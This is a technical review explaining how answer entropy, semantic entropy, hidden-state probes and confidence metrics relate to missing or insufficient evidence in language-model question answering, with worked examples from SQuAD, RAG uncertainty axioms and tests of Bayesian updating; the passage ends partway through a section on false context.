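# Answer entropy, hidden states and missing evidence in language models

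## What is measured: evidence, entropy, confidence and correctness

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text; software picks one, adds it to the prompt and repeats the step until the answer is complete. People use these models to answer questions about documents, medical records or search results by putting the relevant material in the prompt with the question. Sometimes the material lacks the information needed to answer. The model often still answers just as fluently, so a reader can't tell from the wording whether the material supported the answer.

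To look for signs of missing evidence or a wrong answer, some researchers ask a model the same question several times and measure how much its answers differ, usually as entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they vary more. Others record the numbers the model computes while it processes the prompt, and test whether these indicate either problem before the model writes the first word of its answer. Both kinds of work involve four quantities that are easy to confuse: whether the evidence is sufficient, how much the answers vary, how confident the model is, and whether the answer is correct.

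### One question, three conditions

SQuAD, a widely used set of reading questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, includes the question "What was the theme of Super Bowl 50?" The right answer is "golden anniversary". In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) put this question to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. When he included the full paragraph, every sampled answer he lists was "golden anniversary". Without the paragraph, the model answered "Celebration of Champions" twice, and "Celebration of greatness", "Legacy Game" and "Broncos vs. Panthers" once each.

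Suppose someone deletes only the sentence that names the theme. The prompt still contains a paragraph about the right game, which a careless reader could mistake for adequate support, but it no longer contains the answer. Van Buuren's partial conditions are cruder because he keeps the first part of each paragraph and drops the rest, which may or may not remove the answer.

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, use the term evidence state for a question together with the particular material the model receives. Closed-book answering means answering with no supporting text. In deployed systems, the text often comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component fetches documents and adds them to the prompt. Such a system can easily produce the in-between condition, because a search for Super Bowl 50 returns pages about Super Bowl 50 whether or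 not they mention the theme.

Two definitions of "enough evidence" are in use. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a property of the text. A context is sufficient if the information in it yields a plausible answer to the question. This test can be applied without knowing the right answer, and a document that states a falsehood can pass it. A context is insufficient if the reader would have to guess to fill a gap in it. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but it does if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The paragraph without its key sentence and a blank page are equally insufficient by this test.

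Li and colleagues measure sufficiency by the model's success instead. They have a fixed model answer several times from the same evidence state, grade each answer, and take the fraction that is correct as the success rate. The same evidence state can be sufficient for one model and insufficient for another, because models retain different facts from training. By this measure, a model that has memorized the theme of Super Bowl 50 has enough evidence to answer a question about it even with no text.

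### What the model computes before it answers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the steps that follow. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the vector at every position twice. An attention block gathers information from the current position and earlier ones and adds it to the vector. A feed-forward block then works on that position alone and adds its own result. With h(ℓ) for the vector after layer ℓ:

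h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

The hidden state at a given layer and token position is a vector, several thousand numbers long in common models. A model with 32 layers produces 16,000 hidden states for a prompt of 500 tokens.

The hidden states at each position can depend only on the tokens up to and including that position. So the last token of the prompt, called the prompt end here, is the only input position whose hidden states can depend on the whole prompt, including both the question and the documents. The model computes its first answer token from the final-layer state at the prompt end. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this step as softmax(W·LN(h)), where h is that final-layer state. The model rescales h, multiplies the result by a matrix W to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and uses the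 softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

The model computes the hidden states at prompt end before it writes any of the answer. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) call this position the "token before generating" and compare it with the last token of the finished answer. The hidden state at that last token also depends on what the model has written, so a warning signal found there may come from the wording of the answer. A signal at prompt end cannot come from the wording, but it may still reflect the coming answer as well as the evidence, because the same vector determines the probabilities of the first answer token.

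### Next-token entropy and answer entropy

The formula for entropy is always H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each outcome and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Studies differ in which outcomes they sum over.

Next-token entropy is calculated over the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary at one position. The model already computes these probabilities, so the measure needs no extra model runs. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (Gwak, Son and Kim, 2025) averages this entropy over the tokens of each step in a chain of reasoning.

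For answer entropy, the outcomes are whole answers, and the result can differ greatly from the entropy of the next token. "Celebration of Champions" and "Celebration of greatness" open with the same words, so a model could put nearly all its probability on that opening and still be split between the two answers. A model may also be split between opening with "The" and opening with "Golden" when both lead to the same theme. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, but the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length, so nobody can list them all. Researchers instead run the same prompt several times and use each answer's share of the samples as p.

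Suppose one answer appears four times in ten samples, a second four times and a third twice. The shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats, H = 0.4 × 0.916 + 0.4 × 0.916 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 1.05. If instead one answer appears four times and six others once each, H = 0.4 × 0.916 + 6 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 1.75.

Sampling confidence, the share of the most frequent answer, is 0.4 in both cases. Unlike entropy, it ignores how the other six answers are distributed. *Evoking User Memory* (2026) states that, for a fixed top share, entropy is highest when the remaining share is spread evenly across the other answers. With seven distinct answers and a top share of 0.4, the maximum is 1.75 nats, which the second set of ten reaches. Conversely, a low enough entropy guarantees a high top share. When only two answers are possible, each measure determines the other, so the choice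 between them hardly matters.

Such estimates depend on how the researcher samples. With ten samples, the estimated entropy cannot exceed log 10, or 2.30 nats, however many answers the model might produce. The estimate also depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens the next-token probabilities when it is low and flattens them when it is high. Van Buuren used 0.7, while Kossen and colleagues used 1. Entropy values are therefore not directly comparable between studies that sample differently.

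### Grouping answers by meaning

Van Buuren restricted answers to one to three words and compared them as text, after minor normalization. This method fails with longer answers. If a model answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital Paris" three times, comparing the text gives three distinct answers and an entropy of 1.09 nats, although the model has given the same answer ten times.

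Semantic entropy removes the false spread. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers, group those that mean the same, and compute entropy over the groups. Two answers belong together if each entails (logically implies) the other, given the question. A second language model judges entailment. The procedure compares each answer in turn with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. A group's probability is the sum of its answers' probabilities or, in the simpler "discrete" version, the group's share of the samples. The ten Paris answers form a single group, so their semantic entropy is zero.

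The grouping step introduces its own errors. A model asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". Because the two answers do not entail each other, the procedure put them in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable, though the difference was probably irrelevant to anyone asking. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares automatic grouping with a human rater's and reports pairwise agreement between 0.80 and 0.89 for two entailment-based methods. The model that judges entailment also varies between studies. Farquhar and colleagues settled on GPT-3.5, whereas *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false outputs, uses a much smaller RoBERTa model because the first choice would not run on the available system.

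### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a language model's hidden states, while the model stays unchanged. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. To train one, a researcher runs the model on many prompts, saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, labels each saved state, and fits the weights by logistic regression so that the output is high for one label and low for the other.

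What a successful probe shows depends on the labels it was trained to predict. If the researcher removed the key passage from half of the prompts, the label can record whether the passage is there. Correctness labels require a reference answer to every question. Kossen and colleagues train their semantic entropy probes on answer-entropy labels, which require repeated sampling but no reference answers.

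Researchers don't know in advance which layer carries a property most clearly, so they commonly fit one probe per layer and compare the results. The best layer is not always the last. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) asked a Llama model with 8 billion parameters whether it could answer school mathematics problems, and computed the probability of "Yes" from the hidden state at each layer and position. This method is not strictly a probe, because it involves no training, but its results also depend on where the hidden state is taken from. The separation between problems the model could and could not solve was clearest at layer 27, several layers below the top.

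If someone tries every layer and reports the best score on the test questions, that score partly reflects luck. To avoid this, researchers can choose the layer on one set of questions and report the score on another set that was not used for training or for choosing the layer. The test questions must also be new, because if a question appears in training with its evidence and in testing without it, a probe can score well by responding to the question and ignoring the evidence. Li and colleagues avoid this leak in their own training by keeping all evidence states of a question on the same side of the split.

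### Scoring a confidence estimate

Scores of this kind include a probe's output, sampling confidence and pre-answer confidence, which is an estimate, made at the end of the prompt, of how likely the model is to answer correctly. The "Yes" probability used by Chen and colleagues is an example of pre-answer confidence. Three measures are often used to judge such scores, and five invented answers illustrate them. Three of the answers are correct, with confidence 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two are wrong, with confidence 0.6 and 0.3.

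AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The five answers form six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher score in every pair except the one where it scores 0.4 and the wrong answer scores 0.6, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. When a probe detects missing evidence, each pair consists of one prompt without the evidence and one with it.

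Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often answers are correct, so about 80% of answers with confidence 0.8 should be correct. A calibrated score can still be useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. If a model is right on 60% of a set of questions and its confidence is 0.6 on every one, calibration is perfect but AUROC is 0.5.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, counting 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For the five answers, the squared gaps are 0.01, 0.09, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.09, which average 0.18. Poor calibration and poor ranking both raise the score. Hard questions also raise it, which makes Brier scores difficult to compare across datasets. A model that always gives a confidence of 0.9 and is right nine times in ten scores 0.09, even though its confidence does not distinguish one question from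 another.

Li and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the untrained pre-answer confidence of Kimi K2.6, a large language model, on real emergency-department cases. Platt scaling adjusts all scores by a single formula and keeps their order. The Brier score fell from 0.219 to 0.124, while AUROC, which depends only on that order, stayed at 0.686.

### How the four quantities come apart

Van Buuren measured the Super Bowl cases in the table below. Joren and colleagues describe the remaining case but did not measure its entropy.

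| Case | Is the text sufficient? | Answer entropy (nats) | Sampling confidence | Is the answer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theme of Super Bowl 50, full paragraph | Yes | 0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Theme of Super Bowl 50, no text | No | 1.33 | 0.4 | No |
| Which team represented the AFC, no text | No | 0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| What "AFC" stands for, no text | No | 0 | 1.0 | No |
| Facts all present, wrongly combined | Yes | Not measured | Not measured | No |

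Without any text, GPT-4o mini named the Denver Broncos every time, which is right and presumably memorized. It just as consistently expanded "AFC" to the Asian Football Confederation, a real organization in another sport, where the paragraph meant the American Football Conference. Van Buuren calls the first pattern "memorized", the second "biased", and the scattered answers about the theme "uncertain". Entropy and sampling confidence are identical for the Broncos and the confederation, so no calculation on the sampled answers alone can separate the right answer from the wrong one. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in a classification task, where a 3-billion-parameter model misread the word "bug" in a software context with low entropy. Farquhar and colleagues accordingly claim only that semantic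 entropy helps detect answers that are wrong and arbitrary, and they exclude errors that a model repeats consistently.

Scattered answers are sometimes correct. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the correct variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. The model's success rate on that prompt is between 0 and 100%, but a study that grades one reply per question will record only whether that reply was right or wrong.

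Models often answer correctly even when the text they are given is insufficient. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 did so in 35 to 62% of such cases. They attribute most of this to facts learned in training, but some cases remained after they removed the questions that the models could answer without the text. Some of these were yes/no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In others, a fragment of the text supplied the one link that the model lacked. In a few, the automatic rater had wrongly labeled the text insufficient. The rater was 93% accurate when checked against human labels on 115 examples.

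Wrong answers from sufficient text also have several causes. Some models failed to combine the facts, particularly when a question needed several steps or arithmetic. Sometimes the source contradicted the dataset's reference answer, so the grader marked the model wrong for following its source. In many cases, Joren and colleagues could not determine the cause.

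## What theory says entropy should do as evidence arrives

On average, evidence lowers entropy. Let Y be the answer to a question and C a piece of evidence that could turn out in several ways. Probability theory guarantees that

H(Y|C) ≤ H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy over answers before anyone sees the evidence C. H(Y|C) is the average entropy afterwards, with each possible value of C weighted by its probability. H(Y|C) is never higher than H(Y), and the two are equal only if C and Y are independent. Because this is guaranteed only on average, a particular finding can still raise entropy, even if it is very informative.

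### How good evidence can raise entropy

Suppose an archivist wants to know which of three clerks wrote an unsigned letter. The main clerk wrote 90% of the office's letters and the other two wrote 5% each. The main clerk used green ink for 5% of his letters, while the others used it for 80% of theirs. This letter is in green ink.

Bayes' rule multiplies each clerk's starting probability by the chance that he would use green ink. The products are 0.045, 0.04 and 0.04, which sum to 0.125. Dividing each product by this sum gives the new probabilities.

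| | How often | Main clerk | Second clerk | Third clerk | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking the ink | | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.394 |
| Green ink | 1 in 8 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.097 |
| Other ink | 7 in 8 | 0.977 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.125 |

Green ink nearly triples the entropy, to just under the maximum for three answers (log 3, or 1.099). The average entropy over both outcomes is 1/8 × 1.097 + 7/8 × 0.125 = 0.246, which is below the starting 0.394, as the inequality requires. The inequality holds because the starting probabilities are the average of the two sets of new ones, with the same weights. For the main clerk, 1/8 × 0.36 + 7/8 × 0.977 = 0.90. A weighted average of distributions always has at least as much entropy as the distributions have on average.

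The green ink is still good evidence. It raised the second clerk's probability from 0.05 to 0.32, which is a move toward the truth if he wrote the letter. Suppose we then find a postmark that appears on 90% of his letters but only 2% of the others'. His probability rises to 0.95 and entropy drops to 0.21. Anyone who kept only the evidence that lowered entropy would have discarded the ink. The ink would also score zero on van Buuren's resolution ratio, which is the share of no-text entropy that a given text removes.

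People who design experiments use the average instead. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) defines an experiment's expected information gain as the expected fall in entropy over its possible outcomes. Before anyone checks the ink, the expected information gain from checking it is 0.394 − 0.246 = 0.148 nats.

The inequality holds for someone who updates by Bayes' rule and meets each kind of evidence as often as they expect to. A language model may do neither, and in most experiments a researcher decides which text to delete. So the inequality is a standard for comparison, but it does not predict what a given model will do.

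### Uncertainty that evidence cannot remove

A gambler who knows that a coin is fair has an entropy of 0.693 nats (log 2) over the next flip. So does a gambler who knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal chances. One flip removes all the uncertainty in the second case, but even a thousand flips of the fair coin leave the next flip as uncertain as before. Statisticians call uncertainty that more data can reduce epistemic, and the rest aleatoric.

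Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, point out that we cannot distinguish these situations using separate predictions of the next observation. Predicted sequences can reveal the difference, because the gambler expects the trick coin to repeat its first result and the fair coin to vary. Answer entropy has the same limitation as separate predictions, since it is calculated from separate answers to one prompt.

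Ambiguous questions produce uncertainty that documents cannot remove. "Who won the World Cup in 2011?" has three good answers: India in men's cricket, Japan in women's football and New Zealand in men's rugby. A model with complete records of all three tournaments could reasonably split its answers among the three winners. Entropy would fall if the user named the sport, but not if the system fetched more match reports.

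### Why low entropy does not imply truth

Entropy depends on how large the probabilities are, not on which answer each one belongs to. Swapping the main clerk's 0.977 with the second clerk's 0.011 would leave the entropy at 0.125.

Even a perfect reasoner is sometimes confidently wrong. The main clerk wrote 97.7% of the letters in other ink, and the second or third clerk wrote the remaining 2.3%. For that 2.3%, checking the ink lowers the archivist's entropy but moves him further from the truth. His probabilities are still calibrated because they match these proportions. Without calibration, low entropy doesn't show that an answer is likely to be right. For example, GPT-4o mini's answers about the Asian Football Confederation agreed but were wrong, and a false document can produce the same result.

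### A criterion from missing-data statistics

Statisticians can handle missing information, such as skipped survey questions, with multiple imputation, which Donald Rubin set out in 1987. The analyst fills each gap several times with random draws from a model of what the missing value might have been, repeats the analysis on each completed dataset, and compares the results. The more the results differ, the more uncertainty the gaps have caused. Filling in every missing body-mass index with the average hides that uncertainty and undercounts obesity, because the average is usually below the cutoff for obesity.

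Van Buuren treats each sampled answer from a language model as the result from one completed dataset. On this view, the model implicitly fills in the missing part of the paragraph and answers accordingly. He uses entropy in place of variance, which can't be computed for a set of phrases. His criterion is that uncertainty should grow with the amount of missing information.

Deleting text should not always raise entropy, because the amount of missing text is not the same as the amount of missing information. If the model remembers the answer from training, or if the deleted paragraph was irrelevant, entropy should stay the same. When sources conflict, deleting one should lower entropy. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and a source that is right 90% of the time supports one of them. Reading that source lowers entropy from 0.693 to 0.325. If a second, independent source of equal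 reliability supports the other answer, entropy returns to 0.693. Deleting the second source lowers entropy to 0.325 again, although the reader now has less evidence.

A model that repeats one wrong answer when the text is missing fails the criterion. Van Buuren suggests that the softmax step may cause this by concentrating probability on the leading answer. But softmax gives equal probabilities whenever the scores are equal, so this does not explain why a model that lacks the information assigns such unequal scores.

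### Axioms for retrieved text

The criterion concerns only the amount of information. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, also consider what the retrieved text supports. They compare the model's answer to a question before and after a retrieval system adds text, and propose five axioms for how uncertainty should change.

| Axiom | The model's answer | The added text | Uncertainty should |
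|---|---|---|---|
| Positively consistent | Stays the same | Supports it | Fall |
| Negatively consistent | Stays the same | Contradicts it | Rise |
| Positively changed | Changes | Contradicts the old answer, supports the new | Fall |
| Negatively changed | Changes | Supports the old answer, contradicts the new | Rise |
| Neutrally consistent | Stays the same | Has no bearing on it | Stay about the same |

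For example, if a model still names Wembley as Manchester United's stadium after reading a document that names Old Trafford, it should be less certain than before. Similarly, the main clerk is still the archivist's best guess after he sees the green ink, but the entropy over his possible answers is much higher.

The axioms assume that the text is true and does not contradict itself, so they do not cover conflicting sources. The two axioms for changed answers follow from a further assumption, that a correct answer always has lower uncertainty than a wrong one. This requires an AUROC of 1, which is a reasonable goal for an error detector but is not implied by Bayes' rule.

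Soudani and colleagues tested seven uncertainty measures and found that none satisfied all five axioms. They used Llama2-chat and Mistral, two older models with 7 billion parameters each, and 3,000 questions from each of three datasets. The measures included entropy over answers, semantic entropy, variants that give more weight to words that matter to the meaning, and three scores of how similar the sampled answers are.

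The main failure was that uncertainty fell when the model ended up wrong. The figures below are average semantic entropies for Llama2-chat on PopQA, a set of factual questions, with a relevant document added. They exceed the 2.30-nat limit for ten samples because the calculation uses the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, not how often each answer appears in the sample.

| What the model did | Without text | With text | Required change |
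|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct answer | 4.68 | 3.11 | Fall |
| Replaced a wrong answer with a correct one | 4.88 | 3.05 | Fall |
| Kept a wrong answer | 4.39 | 4.11 | Rise |
| Replaced a correct answer with a wrong one | 4.83 | 3.69 | Rise |

On this dataset, all seven measures fell on average in all four situations, though the drop for wrong answers that the model kept was not statistically significant.

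With Llama2-chat, an irrelevant document also lowered the average semantic entropy across all PopQA questions, from 4.86 to 4.37. But on questions where the answer stayed the same, entropy rose from 3.90 to 4.32, so the overall fall must have come from questions where the document changed the answer. Only the two meaning-weighted variants partly satisfied the axiom for irrelevant text with this model.

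The main version of these tests counts every correct answer as one the text supports and every wrong answer as one it contradicts, but a search engine can return text that does neither. A second version used an entailment classifier to compare the answer with the text. The same failures appeared for wrong answers, although this version counted neutral text as support.

Soudani and colleagues then used a separate fact-checking model to adjust each score according to how well the text supported the final answer. On NQ-open, a set of questions from Google searches, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.76. They attribute the improvement to better compliance with the axioms, but the share of cases that satisfied the axiom for unchanged wrong answers fell slightly, from 33.8% to 32.5%. A simpler explanation is that the fact-checking model compares the answer with the text, whereas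 semantic entropy measures only how much the answers vary.

### Whether models update like Bayesians

The conditioning inequality depends on the archivist's possible new beliefs averaging back to his old ones. Falck and colleagues tested whether a similar property holds when language models predict from examples in the prompt. In their illustration, a drug trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients, and a model generates results for the other 50. The generated results add no new information. They may shift the forecast in a single run, but the average forecast over many runs should stay the same. This is the martingale property, and a model that lacks it cannot be doing exact Bayesian inference on data whose order doesn't matter.

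In one experiment, models continued a sequence of 50 simulated coin flips. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, departures from that range became more frequent. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated in the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. Epistemic uncertainty should also shrink at a known rate as the data grow. It shrank too slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few examples.

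How much these violations matter is open to dispute. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that models change their predictions when someone reorders the same examples, which no exact Bayesian would do, but they measure how much prediction quality suffers. After 256 binary observations, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions, blended with a 1% uniform component, were only 0.020 bits per observation worse than an ideal Bayesian's, so a model can fail the exact test and still predict almost as well. However, this evidence comes from simple sequences, which pose a different kind of problem from a paragraph with a missing sentence.

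In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved closer to ordinary use by having Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one sequence. The model's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. On a set of commonsense questions, the settled answers were 50% accurate, compared with 78% when the model answered directly. Starting the sequence with five separately sampled answers reduced the drift and restored accuracy to 78%.

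Newer models can update on evidence much more accurately when they reason in writing first. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds of fictional proteins, gave models all the relevant probabilities, and compared their stated beliefs with the exact Bayesian result after each experiment. Without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the true protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian agent did. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B matched the agent. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close only when it could run code.

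### What theory says about hidden states

Those gains came from text that the models wrote after the prompt. A probe at the end of the prompt could therefore miss a conclusion that a model reaches only by writing out the calculation.

Hidden states can also be more informative than what the model writes. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced a score for how well a model's changes in belief correlate with those that Bayes' theorem prescribes, and reported higher scores for larger and more capable models. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the score to games with hidden information. In early rounds, belief changes read from the models' activations were substantially closer to Bayesian than those the models stated.

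A successful linear probe shows that a hidden state contains information about a property in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It does not show that later steps of the model extract that information too, or that the model has judged the property. The prompt-end state and the sufficiency of the text both depend only on the prompt, so a relationship between them would be unsurprising. If prompts without the key passage are shorter, for example, a probe could separate them by length. Even a transformer with random weights computes different states for different prompts, and a probe might tell some of them apart.

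Correctness is harder to predict from the hidden states at the end of the prompt because it also depends on facts about the world. A model may represent two questions as equally familiar even though it learned the right answer to one and a wrong answer to the other. A probe can predict which answer will be wrong only if the hidden states differ in a way that tends to accompany errors.

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. Chlon and colleagues test this separately from decoding, using activation patching, which replaces activations from one run of the model with those from another.

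## Experiments that vary the evidence and measure the answers

The simplest way to study the effect of evidence uses only the model's inputs and outputs. A researcher deletes part of a supporting text, asks the model the same question several times, and checks whether the answers vary more than with the full text. Other experiments replace the text with a false version or add hints one at a time.

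### Deleting part of a paragraph

Van Buuren's criterion is that uncertainty should grow with the amount of missing information. He tested it on 400 SQuAD paragraphs, with one question per paragraph because questions about the same paragraph are not independent. For each question he kept the first 0, 10, 30, 50 or 100% of the paragraph's characters, and GPT-4o mini answered each version ten times in separate requests. As he removed more text, average accuracy fell and average entropy rose.

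To express how much a piece of text helps, he defines the resolution ratio:

ρ = (H₀ − H) / H₀

The ratio is (H₀ − H)/H₀, where H₀ is the answer entropy without any text and H is the entropy with the text. If the text raises entropy, the ratio is set to 0. For the question about the theme of Super Bowl 50, H₀ was 1.33 nats and the full paragraph reduced entropy to 0, so the ratio is 1. If half the paragraph had left the model evenly split between two answers, entropy would have been 0.69 nats and the ratio 0.48.

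When H₀ is 0, the formula would divide by zero, so van Buuren sets the ratio to 0 there too. This hides some large effects. The paragraph changed all ten expansions of "AFC" from wrong to right, but the ratio for that question is 0, the same as for the Broncos question, where the paragraph changed nothing. The gain in accuracy distinguishes the two questions (1 for AFC and 0 for the Broncos), but calculating it requires the correct answer.

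Van Buuren reports that the full paragraph resolved 81% of the no-text entropy. This figure probably leaves out the questions that had no entropy without the text, or compares average entropy with and without the paragraph. A plain average of the ratio over all 400 questions could be at most 76%, because at least 95 of them started with no entropy and so score 0.

He sorts the questions by how the model answered them with the full paragraph and with none.

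| Group | With full text | Without text | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | Always right | Always right, same answer | 54 | 13.5% |
| Biased | Always right | Always wrong, same answer | 41 | 10.2% |
| Uncertain | Always right | Answers vary | 175 | 43.8% |
| Other | | | 130 | 32.5% |

He does not describe the last group, but its 130 questions must be ones that the model got wrong at least once with the full paragraph in the prompt. By his definitions, any question that it got right all ten times under that condition belongs to one of the three named groups. Some of the errors may come from the format, since the model had to answer in one to three words.

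The memorized and biased groups together contain 95 questions for which the model gave the same answer every time without the text. That answer was wrong for 41 of them (43%), so zero entropy was weak evidence that an answer was correct.

### Whether entropy beats sampling confidence

Van Buuren concludes that entropy responds to missing text and that sampling confidence largely does not. On the 148 questions he calls context-sensitive, accuracy without text was 0.05, but the most frequent answer still made up 0.52 of the samples on average.

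Van Buuren chose these questions using three thresholds. The full text had to raise accuracy by at least 0.6, entropy without text had to be at least 0.5 nats, and entropy with the full text had to be at most 0.05. Ten samples can't produce an entropy between 0 and 0.33, so the last condition means that all ten full-text answers agreed. Sampling confidence therefore started at 1.0, and it did respond when he removed the text, falling by about half. The thresholds also guarantee that removing the text raises entropy for every question in the subset, and van Buuren acknowledges that the subset's favorable pattern is partly a result of how he selected it.

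The most frequent answer's share (0.52) is far above the accuracy (0.05), so it is a poor guide to the chance of being right. Entropy can't be compared with accuracy in this way because it is measured in nats. There is no basis for calling an entropy of 1.3 too high or too low for an accuracy of 0.05.

The regression results allow a fairer comparison. Van Buuren fitted two quadratic curves, one predicting each question's accuracy from its entropy and the other from its sampling confidence. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that a curve explains.

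| Questions | Text kept | R² for confidence | R² for entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 10% | 0.212 | 0.249 |
| All 400 | 30% | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| All 400 | 50% | 0.186 | 0.243 |
| Context-sensitive | 10% | 0.251 | 0.306 |
| Context-sensitive | 30% | 0.289 | 0.335 |
| Context-sensitive | 50% | 0.307 | 0.355 |

Entropy does better in every row, but in the full sample it leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained, and its largest lead there is 0.057. Van Buuren describes this lead as 31% more variance explained, which is correct as a relative figure. He gives no margin of error for the difference, so it's hard to tell how large it would be with another 400 questions.

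Entropy can be expected to do better than sampling confidence because it also depends on how the samples are divided among the less frequent answers. The two sets of ten samples described earlier both have a sampling confidence of 0.4, but one is split four, four and two, while the other has one answer given four times and six given once each. If the most frequent answer is wrong, the right answer could still account for four samples in the first set but only one in the second.

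The entropy, confidence and accuracy all come from the same ten samples, so they are linked regardless of how reliable the model is. For example, accuracy can't exceed the share of the most frequent answer, so ten different answers mean an accuracy of at most 0.1. Grading ten new answers would show how well entropy predicts the accuracy of answers that weren't used to calculate it.

Van Buuren also plots accuracy against the resolution ratio and against confidence. In the context-sensitive subset, accuracy rises steadily as the ratio increases, but it rises and falls as confidence increases. The comparison is uneven because the resolution ratio uses a second set of ten samples, taken without text, while the confidence score uses only one set.

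His way of deleting text is also a problem. Suppose a paragraph names the teams in its first sentence and the theme in its last. Keeping only the first half leaves all the evidence for a question about the teams and none for a question about the theme. The average entropy at 50% combines both kinds of question, so a smooth rise in the average could come from abrupt jumps at different points for different questions. The curve therefore doesn't show that entropy rises gradually for any single question. Deleting only the sentence with the answer, and comparing the result with deleting an irrelevant sentence of the same length, would separate the effect of losing evidence from the effect of losing text.

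### Why ten samples understate entropy

Entropy calculated from a small sample is too low on average, because answers the model could give but didn't in that sample contribute nothing. The error grows with the number of possible answers. The table shows the average estimate from ten samples when all answers are equally likely.

| Possible answers | True entropy (nats) | Average estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|
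| 2 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.77 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 2.01 |

This bias shrinks the difference between well-supported and unsupported answers, so it can't explain the rise that van Buuren found, though it does distort the size of that rise. If a text narrows ten equally likely answers to two, the true resolution ratio is 0.70, but the average estimates in the table give 0.64.

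Sampling confidence is also biased toward certainty. If ten answers are equally likely, each has a true share of 0.1, but the most common answer in ten samples will usually appear two or three times, giving it a share of 0.2 or 0.3.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* measured the error on real questions. For five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, it compared semantic entropy from ten samples with a reference value from 100 samples. The small samples gave values that were too low on average. Its correction borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If many answers appear only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared at all. The basic formula estimates the total number of answers as

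k × n / (n − f)

where n is the number of samples, k is the number of different answers among them and f is the number of answers that appear exactly once. For one answer given four times and six given once each, this gives 7 × 10 / 4, or about 17 possible answers, of which the sample showed seven.

An entropy estimate that uses a refined version of this formula was more accurate. On questions from SQuAD 2.0, it reduced the mean squared error from 1.43 to 0.75 for Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, and from 0.18 to 0.12 for Gemma-3, a Google model whose answers needed less correction. But the correction can't help with biased questions, because ten identical answers provide no evidence that another answer exists.

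### False text and conflicting text

A false passage differs from a missing one because it supplies an answer. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, illustrate this by asking Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, who the president of the United States is. Given only the question, its highest-scoring first token was "Joe", with a raw score of 30.62. When the prompt claimed that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the model adopted the claim, and the first piece of "Oliver" scored 45.28. A vague prompt that only mentioned the election produced a cautious reply with a top score of 23.25.

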